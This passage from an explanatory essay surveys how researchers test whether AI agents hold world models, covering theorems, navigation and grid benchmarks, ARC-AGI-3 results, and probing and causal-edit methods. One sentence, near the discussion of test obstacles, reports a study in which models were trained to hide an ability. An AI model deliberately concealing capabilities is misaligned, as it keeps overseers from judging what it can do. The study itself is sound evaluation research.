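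Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that reveal the same probabilities. The goal "at most seven openings in ten tries" covers 968 possible orders of success and failure, but a goal with two alternatives is enough, such as a single opening or an unbroken run of failures. If a door opens 30 per cent of the time, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one opening (0.3), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (0.240). Those two choices place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original proof. Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiments.

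### New goals and new environments

An agent that can reach any goal in a fixed environment may still not know what would happen if somebody altered it. Richens and colleagues conclude this by comparing their theorem with the one from 2024.

Suppose a red light above the fire door is on whenever the door is locked. To plan in the building as it is, the robot only needs to know that the light and the lock change together, not whether the lock controls the light, the light's switch controls the lock, or something else controls both. But if an electrician disconnects the light, a robot that knows only that the two change together can't work out whether the door is still locked.

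An agent therefore needs strictly less knowledge to pursue new goals than to adapt to new environments. Locking a corridor changes the environment, so an agent that perfectly meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem could still respond badly to some closures.

### What an experimenter would have to establish

Both theorems assume that the agent is competent, and neither provides a finite test for this. Cifuentes counts the goals that the original statement covers and finds that even an environment with two states and two actions has more than 10⁷⁷ goals of depth 2, too many to test an agent on them all.

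An experimenter might test the robot on only the few goals the proof needs, but measuring its regret requires knowing the best possible success rate, which for the stiff door depends on the probability the test is supposed to find. An experimenter who already has an accurate model of the building can check the robot's competence but doesn't need to extract a model from the robot. Otherwise, they can check competence only in the parts of the building they have measured, and have to assume that it extends to the rest.

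There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because a model can predict an agent's normal activity without covering other actions, as the coin example from Baltieri and colleagues showed. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent is competent at goals that can require any action in any state. A robot that is competent only on its daily round doesn't meet this condition.

The method also requires unusual access to the agent. For each query, the experimenter has to return it to the same starting point with the same history, changing only the goal. This is possible with a saved copy of a program, but a rat would remember the earlier trials, and there is no obvious way to tell it to open a door at most a given number of times. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over k would reduce the number of queries, to about seven for 100 tries.

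The 2024 theorem similarly assumes unlimited, exact access to the policy. According to Levine, nobody yet knows how many experiments would be enough if each revealed only one sampled action, although the case with two variables looks small enough to work out exactly.

### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even if an agent has a causal model and always acts on it, watching it in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model rates best, and that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the observed environment.

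Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain blood pressure level. In that group, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

The drug will also bring people like the other 60 per cent to that level, and the training data contain no evidence of how they would respond there. So although treatment 1 looks better in the training data, across all patients it could work for anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent, and treatment 0 for anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent. In the AI's model, the advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 40 − 80 = −40 to 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points.

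Bellot and colleagues write the lower limit as

min Δ = P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Here Δ is the advantage of treatment 1, Z = 1 means blood pressure is at the level in question, and Y = 1 means the treatment works. P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed in training under each treatment.

They also construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer saw. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. No amount of data from the original environment would reveal which model an AI had.

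An observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the lower limit is above zero. In this example, that would require more than half of the training patients to have had the relevant blood pressure, even if treatment 1 had always worked and treatment 0 had never worked at that blood pressure.

The limits widen if the AI's model of its training environment is slightly wrong. In one calculation, allowing for small errors lowers the limit from −0.4 to −0.55. The limits narrow if the observer has watched the AI in several relevant environments. In the worst case, the change is unspecified, and the AI learns only that something about blood pressure is different. Bellot and colleagues prove that its past behaviour then rules out nothing.

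This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which recovers the causal model by assuming low regret under every local intervention. An observer who had seen the agent's behaviour under all of those interventions would have few left to make predictions about, whereas the delivery robot's owner has seen only twenty closures.

### Is it a world model?

Richens and colleagues have good reasons for calling the model they extract a world model. It is the kind used in model-based reinforcement learning. Applying it repeatedly predicts the course of events under any policy, and a planner could use it directly. The same extraction procedure works without training for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, so it is hard to argue that the information came from the procedure rather than the policy. They conclude that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an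 accurate model.

They add that no agent can learn to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a model in this sense. If so, model-free training lacks what had been one of its main attractions, that it seemed to avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works.

The case against starts with the table-controlled robot in the first section, which would also satisfy the theorem. Its table is like a chart of driving distances between every pair of towns in a country. Someone could compute a rough map from the chart, but a driver can look up distances in it without knowing how the towns are arranged. Saying that an agent "contains" a world model can hide the difference between that driver and someone who navigates with a map.

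The robot with the broken camera strengthens this objection, because under the definition Richens and colleagues use, it can have an accurate model of a building even if it can't tell the rooms apart.

The algorithm needs no probe, so there is no risk that a probe built the model itself. But every goal the algorithm sets names particular states, so the experimenter also has to supply a list of states, which the theorem's wording does not suggest. Levine asks whose variables a recovered model uses, and whether another kind of mind might divide up the world in ways our minds could not express.

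Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses the model they extract, for planning or anything else. If one assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model of the environment, the algorithm can recover that model, including its errors. This comes closer to what people want to know when they ask whether a robot has a map, but it assumes that the robot has one and acts on it.

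## What changed-environment tests have found in AI systems

Nobody can check an agent on every goal that the theorems cover, so researchers studying real systems usually change an environment in a few ways and record what the agent does. Two 2018 studies of navigation agents reached quite different conclusions.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its own movements. Some of its units came to respond in a regular grid pattern, like certain cells in rats' brains. The researchers built this network into an agent that learned to find goals in simulated mazes, including one modelled on Tolman's sunburst maze. When they opened doors that had stayed shut during training, the agent took the new shortcuts. Comparison agents without the grid-like units did much worse.

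Vikas Dhiman and colleagues, in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested an established navigation agent while varying the start, the goal and the layout of the maze. The agent could gather and use information about layouts it had trained on, but not about layouts it had never seen. The two studies' results are compatible because taking a new door in a familiar maze requires a sense of distance and direction, while a new maze requires the agent to learn a layout from scratch during the test. Both studies provide evidence mainly about the first claim, that the agent acts as if it had a model.

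### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known test of this kind in AI uses a city instead of a maze. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. Their street graph has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, each labelled with a compass direction. The taxi records they used give only the places where each ride began and ended, so they generated the routes themselves, in three ways:

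- Shortest paths: the shortest route between two intersections (2.9 million routes).
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest route after random changes to the length of every street, as if traffic had slowed some of them (31 million routes).
- Random walks: routes that wander through the streets (91 million routes).

Each route was a line of text listing the origin, the destination, the turns in order ("east, north, north") and an end marker. The transformers learned to predict the next item in the line without being given a map. For pairs of origin and destination not in the training data, they produced legal routes that reached the destination 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

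Nearly all of their next turns were legal too, but Vafa and colleagues argue that the share of legal turns is a poor measure of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 spaces high, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but it makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

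They therefore propose two measures based on longer continuations. Suppose two taxis are bound for the same address and have reached the same corner by different routes. The same onward routes are open to both, so a model of the city should allow the same continuations after either history. Sequence compression measures how often the transformer allows the same continuations in such cases. Sequence distinction uses pairs of histories that lead to different situations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these real differences that the transformer reproduces, and precision is the share of the transformer's differences that are real. A turn counts as allowed if the transformer gives it a probability above 1 per cent.

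| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some of these low scores are weaker evidence of a faulty map than they appear. A planner with a perfect map that always took the shortest route would give almost no probability to legal turns in the wrong direction, so its recall would also be poor. In the noisy routes, a taxi's earlier turns give some information about which streets were slow on that trip, which could justify different continuations from the same corner. Neither point explains the shortest-path transformer's compression score of 0.10, because a planner would go the same way from a given corner however it had got there.

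Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each transformer's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of origin and destination and fed them to an algorithm that starts with the real intersections and adds a false street only when real streets can't explain a route. Even the map from the random-walk transformer's routes had streets labelled north-west that run east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as this transformer made them. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes don't explain the transformer's map.

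### What a wrong turn does

Vafa and colleagues tested the transformers with detours. At every turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the transformer's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one it had ranked lowest, while making sure that a route to the destination still existed. The following table gives the percentage of trips that remained legal and reached the destination, first with random replacements and then with lowest-ranked ones.

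| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 / 66 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 / 64 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 93 | 74 / 51 |

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 MIT news article, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, in which Vafa says that closing 1 per cent of the streets cuts accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. The article doesn't name the transformer, and the 67 per cent figure doesn't appear in the paper's results, but the shortest-path transformer is the closest match. The article also wrongly reports that detours made all the navigation models fail. The random-walk transformer still performed well when the researchers overruled one turn in ten.

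The test forced a wrong turn with a 1 per cent chance at each step, and did not close any streets. Longer trips were therefore more likely to include a detour. The routes that trained the shortest-path transformer averaged about 38 turns, and the chance of making 38 turns without a detour is 0.99³⁸, or 68 per cent. The transformer completed 66 to 69 per cent of its trips, so it seems to have failed on almost every trip that included even one detour, which is a worse result than the headline suggests.

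The random-walk transformer had an advantage, since random walks often turn away from the destination. It also learned from about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path transformer and was about 17 times larger. Size can't be the main reason it did better, because the noisy-path transformer was just as large and failed almost as badly as the shortest-path one. Variety in the training routes is the more likely explanation, although the amount of training may have helped.

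Every street stayed open, so this is not strictly a blocked-route test. The transformer only needs to recover from an unexpected position, without learning anything new about the city. Success supports the first claim, and the random-walk transformer did act as if it had a street map. The second claim is that someone can compute a model from the policy, and the map reconstructed from the same transformer was poor. A different method might compute a better map from the same policy, but this result shows that an agent can satisfy the first claim without clearly satisfying the second.

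Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on artificially generated games kept playing with almost no errors. They also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seatings, it usually gave different answers about which further clues could be true.

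### Exploring before the question arrives

The Manhattan transformers were trained on the city they were tested on, but a general-purpose language model usually encounters its test environment for the first time during the test. It reads a description of the current state and a record of what it has done so far, then replies with an action. Like a Dyna agent's memory, that record lists the transitions the agent has observed, so these tests mostly measure whether the agent can work out rules from the record and act on them.

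*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for this called WorldTest, which has two phases. In the first, the agent explores an environment without a goal or reward for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of task will follow, but none of the details. In the second, the experimenter derives a new task from the environment, often by changing something in it, and scores the agent only on that task.

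The free exploration rules out one way an agent could take a detour without a world model. A plain cached-value learner would start the second phase with no learned values, because it would never have received a reward.

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple video games, simulations of growing plants and the strategy game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

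- Prediction: the agent watches a partly hidden sequence of frames and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- Change detection: one of the rules changes during the test, and the agent must report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- Planning: the agent gets a target arrangement for part of the grid and must bring it about without resetting.

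Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They also ran five language models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B) once on each problem. The human score was higher than every model's in every environment and on all three types of task.

This comparison strongly favours people. Because some of the recruits had made little effort, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each problem as the human score. On a planning task, where each attempt scores 0 or 1, the human score is 1 even if only five of the 20 people succeed. A model that succeeded equally often would average 0.25. The gap between the best human attempts and the models may well be real, but these scores don't show how a typical person compares.

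People and models explored the environments differently. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people also tended to repeat the same sequence of actions, perhaps to check whether a result was a fluke. Warrier and colleagues report that some models noticed that the test contradicted the rules they had worked out, but still relied on those rules to answer. Spending more didn't reliably improve scores, which rose steadily with a model's cost in only 25 of the 43 environments.

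The design tests three uses of what the agent learned, so it can support the first claim for a wider range of behaviour than a single detour can. It can't support the fourth claim, that the agent consults a model when it chooses. Only the change-detection task alters the rules partway through, and it requires the agent to notice the change but not to find a way round it.

All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

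### Rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard rodent experiments into grids of text characters. The experiments include several mazes, a chamber with levers and a box in which the animal must move to avoid a shock. The agent can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The prompt is the same for every experiment and doesn't mention the goal, so the agent has to discover it from rewards.

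Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate of the 13 models, at 86.7 per cent. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both reached 82.2 per cent, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 68.0 per cent. An agent acting at random reached 38.0 per cent. No rodents performed these tasks. Bugaud estimated their success rate at 78.9 per cent from published learning curves, and describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points.

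The models' scores are probably somewhat too high. Bugaud showed each task in three formats and averaged each model's best results across tasks. He estimates that using only the standard format, a map seen from above, would lower most scores by 5 to 15 points, which could put even Opus 4.7 below the rodent figure. Most of the frontier models also had only ten trials per task in each format, and GPT-4.1 had three.

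A bigger problem in testing for a world model is that the agent can sometimes see the answer. In the original Morris water maze, a rat has to remember where a platform is hidden under cloudy water. In the text version, a symbol marks the platform on the grid, so an agent can succeed without remembering the maze. A simple search program that reads the symbol succeeds every time.

One of Bugaud's comparison agents records which observation follows which action and searches that record for a path to any goal it has already found. By the definition used here, it has a world model and plans with it. Yet it scored zero on every spatial maze, perhaps because it could plan only to goals it had first found by chance. This is in effect a failed positive control, so other agents' failures on the same mazes are weak evidence that they lack a world model.

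None of the nine tasks blocks a route that the agent has learned. At best they support the first claim loosely, by showing that the agent behaves sensibly in a maze. The radial arm maze, where the agent must collect food from four of eight arms without returning to an arm, tests whether it keeps track of what it has done. No open-weight model scored above 10 per cent on this task, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100. Bugaud had first attributed the difficulty to the limits of language models of that size. Newer models succeeded with the same 500 characters of notes, which shows that the interface did not cause the failures.

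### A claim of latent learning

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found Tolman's latent learning in language models. They tested Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on tasks that involve operating a computer or phone screen. In the first phase, a model writes several answers to each question and trains on all of them equally, without rewards. In the second, it trains in the usual way, with rewards for correct answers. The control models receive rewards throughout.

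The unrewarded phase raised average mathematics scores by 2.4 to 12.9 points. After the rewarded phase, models that had gone through both phases scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than the controls. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the rats that explored a maze before it contained food.

The lead over the controls is very small. The largest lead, 3.1 points, is for the smallest Qwen model, and 2.5 of those points come from five extra correct answers on two of the six mathematics tests, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Xiong and colleagues also report each model's best average score during training, which favours scores that are high by chance. They list 500 training steps for each phase, so the two-phase models may have had twice as much training as the controls.

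Even if the effect is real, it need not involve a world model. Training a model on its own answers makes the answers it already prefers more likely. Xiong and colleagues' proof that this improves performance assumes that the preferred answers already tend to be better. More consistent formatting could explain part of the gains, such as one Llama model's rise from 23 to 64 per cent on school arithmetic without any information about which answers were right. Tolman's rats explored a particular maze and later found their way through it. The mathematics problems have no layout to explore, and the screen tasks test general skill at using software, so this experiment can't support any of the four claims.

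### Identifying a hidden machine

In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task as Edward Moore's experimenter, discussed earlier, who had to identify a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. Each hidden machine has between two and nine states. It reads a word made of the letters a and b, moves to a new state at each letter, and accepts or rejects the word depending on its final state. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a given word. It can also propose a complete description of the machine, and if the description is wrong, it receives a word that the described machine and the hidden machine classify differently.

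One of the machines accepts any word that contains a b. Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed a machine that rejects every word and learned that the real one accepts "bba". It then proposed a machine that accepts every word and learned that the real one rejects "aaa". Its third proposal was correct.

Larger machines were much harder to identify. Menaged and colleagues tested six models on 80 machines, 20 in each of four size ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85 per cent of the machines with four or five states, and Gemini 3 Flash identified 15 per cent. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 identified none. No model identified more than a quarter of the machines with eight or nine states. Two standard algorithms, one from 1987, identified every machine, and the models had twice as many queries as the better algorithm needed. The algorithms are a positive control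 showing that the query budget was large enough.

Menaged and colleagues' other controls are unusually good. A language model might have copied those algorithms from its training data, so the researchers compared the sequences of queries and found no exact match. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made proposals in an order that the algorithms never would. To find out why models failed, the researchers gave the words each model had collected to three programs that infer a machine from a fixed list. If any program succeeded, the model had enough evidence but had reasoned badly, and if all three failed, it probably hadn't asked the right questions. Every model failed in both ways, and the weaker ones mostly failed to collect the evidence. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model wasted a fifth of its queries on repeats or on proposals that earlier answers had ruled out.

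At each step, the models saw their earlier queries and the answers but not their earlier reasoning, so they had to work everything out again. Letting them keep the reasoning might raise their scores.

Success on this test is direct evidence that an agent can produce a model, since the correct answer is a model and the experimenter can check it exactly. This evidence comes closest to supporting the second claim, because someone can obtain the model from the agent's outputs. But the test doesn't require the agent to navigate the machine. A person can draw an accurate map of a building and still get around it by habit, so a correct answer is no evidence for the fourth claim.

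### How quickly a failure goes out of date

These studies test particular models, but readers often generalise the results to all language models. The short history of one benchmark suggests that this is risky. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a set of simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal, and must work out what its controls do and how to win by trying things. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The games are meant to measure how well an agent explores, models its environment, sets goals and plans.

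In March 2026, people could solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, July 2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent for that model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. These later scores weaken any conclusion drawn from the March results that language models can't learn how a new environment works.

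The scoring exaggerates how sudden the change was. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), credit for a level is inversely proportional to the square of the number of actions, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. An agent that solved many levels slowly could therefore score close to zero, then raise its score a great deal by wasting fewer moves.

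A high score doesn't prove that an agent has a stored model either, partly because scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around the language model. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a larger effect on 25 public games. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3 per cent in the ARC Prize Foundation's evaluation and 85.1 per cent in Nvidia's harness.

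Nvidia's harness includes an instruction to build a world model. The agent writes a program that reduces the screen to a few important facts and predicts how each action will change them. It compares the predictions with what happens and corrects the program when they differ. Once the program seems reliable, the agent uses it to search for a plan. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) also write world models as programs. They argue that neural world models need a lot of data and transfer poorly to new tasks.

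Agents like this are unusually easy to assess because anyone can read the code they save. The Nvidia agents saved working code for a model in 22 of the 25 games. If the agent is the whole system that receives observations and chooses actions, then the code is part of the agent and meets the definition of a world model. The score doesn't show whether the agent acted on the code, because the same harness also gave the agent a better memory, which could have raised the score too. A researcher could test this by changing a rule in the code and checking whether the agent's moves change to match.

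Without such a harness, the score is the only evidence that an agent has a world model, and a good score can have other explanations. In its paper, the foundation warns that an AI system can do well on new puzzles if its training covered a huge number of similar ones, and it believes this has already happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colours, which was not in the prompt.

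Agents might also succeed through simple tricks. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, claims that strategies requiring no intelligence are enough for all 25 public games, ten of them in a single blind step. This is hard to reconcile with his own finding that a random agent scored zero, and it conflicts with the foundation's tests, which required that random play not solve any level after the first within a million steps. The claim makes more sense if it concerns the opening levels, which the foundation deliberately made easy. Still, it is a good reason to prefer results from games that an AI system's developers have never seen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* lists scores of up to 16.5 per cent on one such hidden set, compared with 36 to 100 per cent on the public games. However, the systems tested on the hidden set had to run offline on a single graphics processor,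 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with the games.

ARC-AGI-3 can support the first claim, for games that are new to the agent. The rules of each game accumulate from level to level, so an agent rarely has to give up something it has learned, and the benchmark isn't quite a changed-environment test. An agent could do very well on it and still go back to a door that is now locked.

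The older failure of the Manhattan transformers still stands as a result, because it concerns what networks with a known design and known training data learned from shortest paths. A better language model released in 2026 doesn't change that. The older AutumnBench and hidden-machine results are also still true of the models that took part, but they no longer justify claims about current models, which would have to be tested again.

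## Checking the verdict against the inside of the network

An agent with a world model may still fail a changed-environment test because it plans badly or because something else about the test hinders it. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* therefore argues that claiming a network lacks a robust world model requires either evidence from inside the network or an argument that the test drew out everything the network can do.

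This makes a large difference with the invented numbers used earlier, where an agent with a map had a 0.9 chance of making the right detour and an agent without one had a 0.15 chance. Failure is then 0.85/0.1 = 8.5 times as probable without a map, so someone who started at even odds should be only 11 per cent confident that the agent has one after seeing it fail. But suppose half of the agents with maps plan so poorly that they do no better than agents without one. The chance of failing with a map rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.475, the ratio falls to 1.8, and confidence that the agent has a map falls only to 36 per cent.

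### Learners that have a model and still fail

Some agents certainly have a model, because their designers gave them one. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation to measure how well such agents adapt. In its simplest version, the agent moves around a small grid with an exit at each end. The reward is 4 at exit 1 and 2 at exit 2, so the agent learns to head for exit 1 from almost everywhere. The experimenters then reduce the reward at exit 1 to 1. They let the agent discover this in a small zone around that exit, and the agent can't leave the zone without ending the run. Finally, they start it in the middle of the grid and record which exit it goes to.

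This is a reward change, and confining the agent to the zone has the same purpose as placing it beside a closed door.

One learner used its model to recalculate the value of every square. It went to exit 2 from the start of the final phase, even when the experimenters made it learn its model much more slowly. Another learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was in, and it needed more training before it reliably changed direction. When the experimenters gave this second learner an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by ten, it did slightly worse than a cached-value learner without that variable.

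Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test stricter by also scoring agents from starting points all over the grid while still confining training to the zone. They compared two learners with the same kind of one-step model. At each step, one updated the value of a randomly chosen square, and the other updated the value of its current square. Both learned the original task equally well, but after the change only the one that updated random squares switched to exit 2.

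The other learner mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. It probably kept walking up to the edge of the zone and turning back, because squares inside the zone were now worth at most 1, while those outside kept values based on the old payment of 4. A cached-value learner that kept going to exit 1 scored higher because it collected the payment of 1. Anyone who used these scores to decide which agent had a model would have chosen the wrong one.

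Three larger systems, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly in these studies, although all three learn a model by design and MuZero had done very well on Atari games. Wan and colleagues think MuZero failed partly because it updated values only for the states it visited. These results are from 2020 and 2022, so they are weak evidence about current systems. But they are failed positive controls, so failing this test can't show that an agent has no model.

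### Obstacles that have nothing to do with the map

An agent may fail for reasons other than poor planning. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a language model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves, and an animal may fail the mirror test because it has no interest in removing the mark on its body.

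Test conditions can also put language models at a disadvantage. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people.

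Limited computation can also hide an ability. A model that must answer immediately may fail a problem it can solve when it writes out intermediate steps. Interference between two procedures inside a network can have the same effect. Researchers who trained a network on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) found that it had formed a general procedure while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

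Obstacles like these could affect some of the tests described earlier, such as the hidden-machine test, in which the models couldn't see their previous reasoning.

The danger is that a defender can always suggest one more obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle lower performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experimenter can check the first condition by removing the obstacle and repeating the test. The second is harder to settle. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over language models that did worse at analogies between strings of letters when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did badly without a tool. Detours raise a similar problem, because remembering that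 a door is closed could count either as a separate demand on memory or as part of having an up-to-date map.

Warrier and colleagues partly ruled out such obstacles by rewording the prompts in their grid worlds. The models' scores changed, but a large gap between models and people remained in every version. But rewording may not be enough. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability, and on a code-writing task only further training brought it back.

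### What use is a model that can't guide action?

The manager of the delivery robot's building could reply that a map the robot can't act on won't get parcels delivered. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) takes a similar view of models that engineers build to train other agents, and calls usefulness in the final task the most robust test of them. Judging the robot by its deliveries seems right for predicting how today's robot will cope with next week's closures, because its failures are good evidence whatever caused them.

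A failed test can mislead somebody who wants to predict how the robot will behave after a small modification. The two learners that Wan and colleagues compared differed only in which square's value they updated. Changing that one rule would let the failing learner pass without any new information about the grid. Anyone who took its failure to mean that it knew nothing about the layout would wrongly expect it to need retraining. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* justifies studying internal models as a way to predict what agents will be able to do in future, and for that purpose a model that an agent currently uses badly is still worth finding.

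### How probes and causal edits work

To find out whether a network contains a map, a researcher can start with a probe. For the delivery robot, the procedure is:

1. Record the network's activity at many moments, each as a list of numbers h, together with the robot's true position (x, y).
2. Fit a simple function from activity to position, usually a linear one, (x̂, ŷ) = Wh + b, choosing W and b to make the errors small.
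3. Test the function on trips that were not used to fit it.

Researchers often report the result as R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average position. Testing on new trips is essential because, if h contains 1,000 numbers and the researcher has only 500 moments to fit, a linear function can usually match any positions, even random ones.

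A high score on new trips may still come from the camera image, which already contains much information about where the robot is. The researcher should therefore fit the same kind of probe to the image itself and to the activity of an untrained network with the same design. The high score is evidence of something learned in training only if it exceeds both of these scores.

A causal edit tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose a probe can read from the robot's activity whether the east door is open:

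1. Record the activity while the robot is in the lobby and the door is open.
2. Change the activity so that the probe reads "closed", and leave the rest alone as far as possible.
3. Let the later stages of the network run, and check whether the robot now turns north.

The researcher can make the change by adding a vector in the direction the probe uses, or by activation patching, which means copying in activity recorded when the door really was closed. Setting part of the activity to zero is cruder and shows only whether that part is needed.

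Almost any large change to a network will alter its behaviour somehow, so the new behaviour has to match what the edited map predicts. An equally large change in a random direction should not produce the same behaviour, nor should an edit to an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the carpet. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that many published edits fall short of this standard. Some affect several behaviours at once, and others work on one input but not on a similar one. Sometimes several different edits have the same effect, so it is unclear which one altered the real cause.

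If the robot plans with a map, an edit to the map should also have lasting effects. The robot should avoid the door for the rest of the trip, not just at the next turn. According to *RolloutFaith* (2026), existing evaluations of visual world models don't track how a single change to the network's internal representation affects later predictions.

| Method | What it adds | Control it needs | Claim it bears on |
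|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | How the agent copes with a change | Agents of known design in the same test | It acts as if it had a model |
| Probe | What information the activity contains | The same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network | Someone can read a model from its activity |
| Causal edit | Whether that information affects the choice as predicted | An equally large edit that should have no such effect | It uses the model |

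### Othello: a board or a collection of rules

The best-known use of these methods is on Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over lines of their opponent's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board. Using probes, they could tell from the network's activity which squares were occupied and by whom. When they edited that activity to change a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell describes two studies of Othello as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world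 models.

Other researchers then examined individual units in the network and found some that followed local rules. One such rule might be that if the last move was on a particular square and the next two squares are occupied, the discs on those two squares change colour. The researchers suggested that the network computes the board state from many such rules. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* accepts that the network represents the board and that the edits work, but calls "world model" too strong a term while this explanation has not been ruled out.

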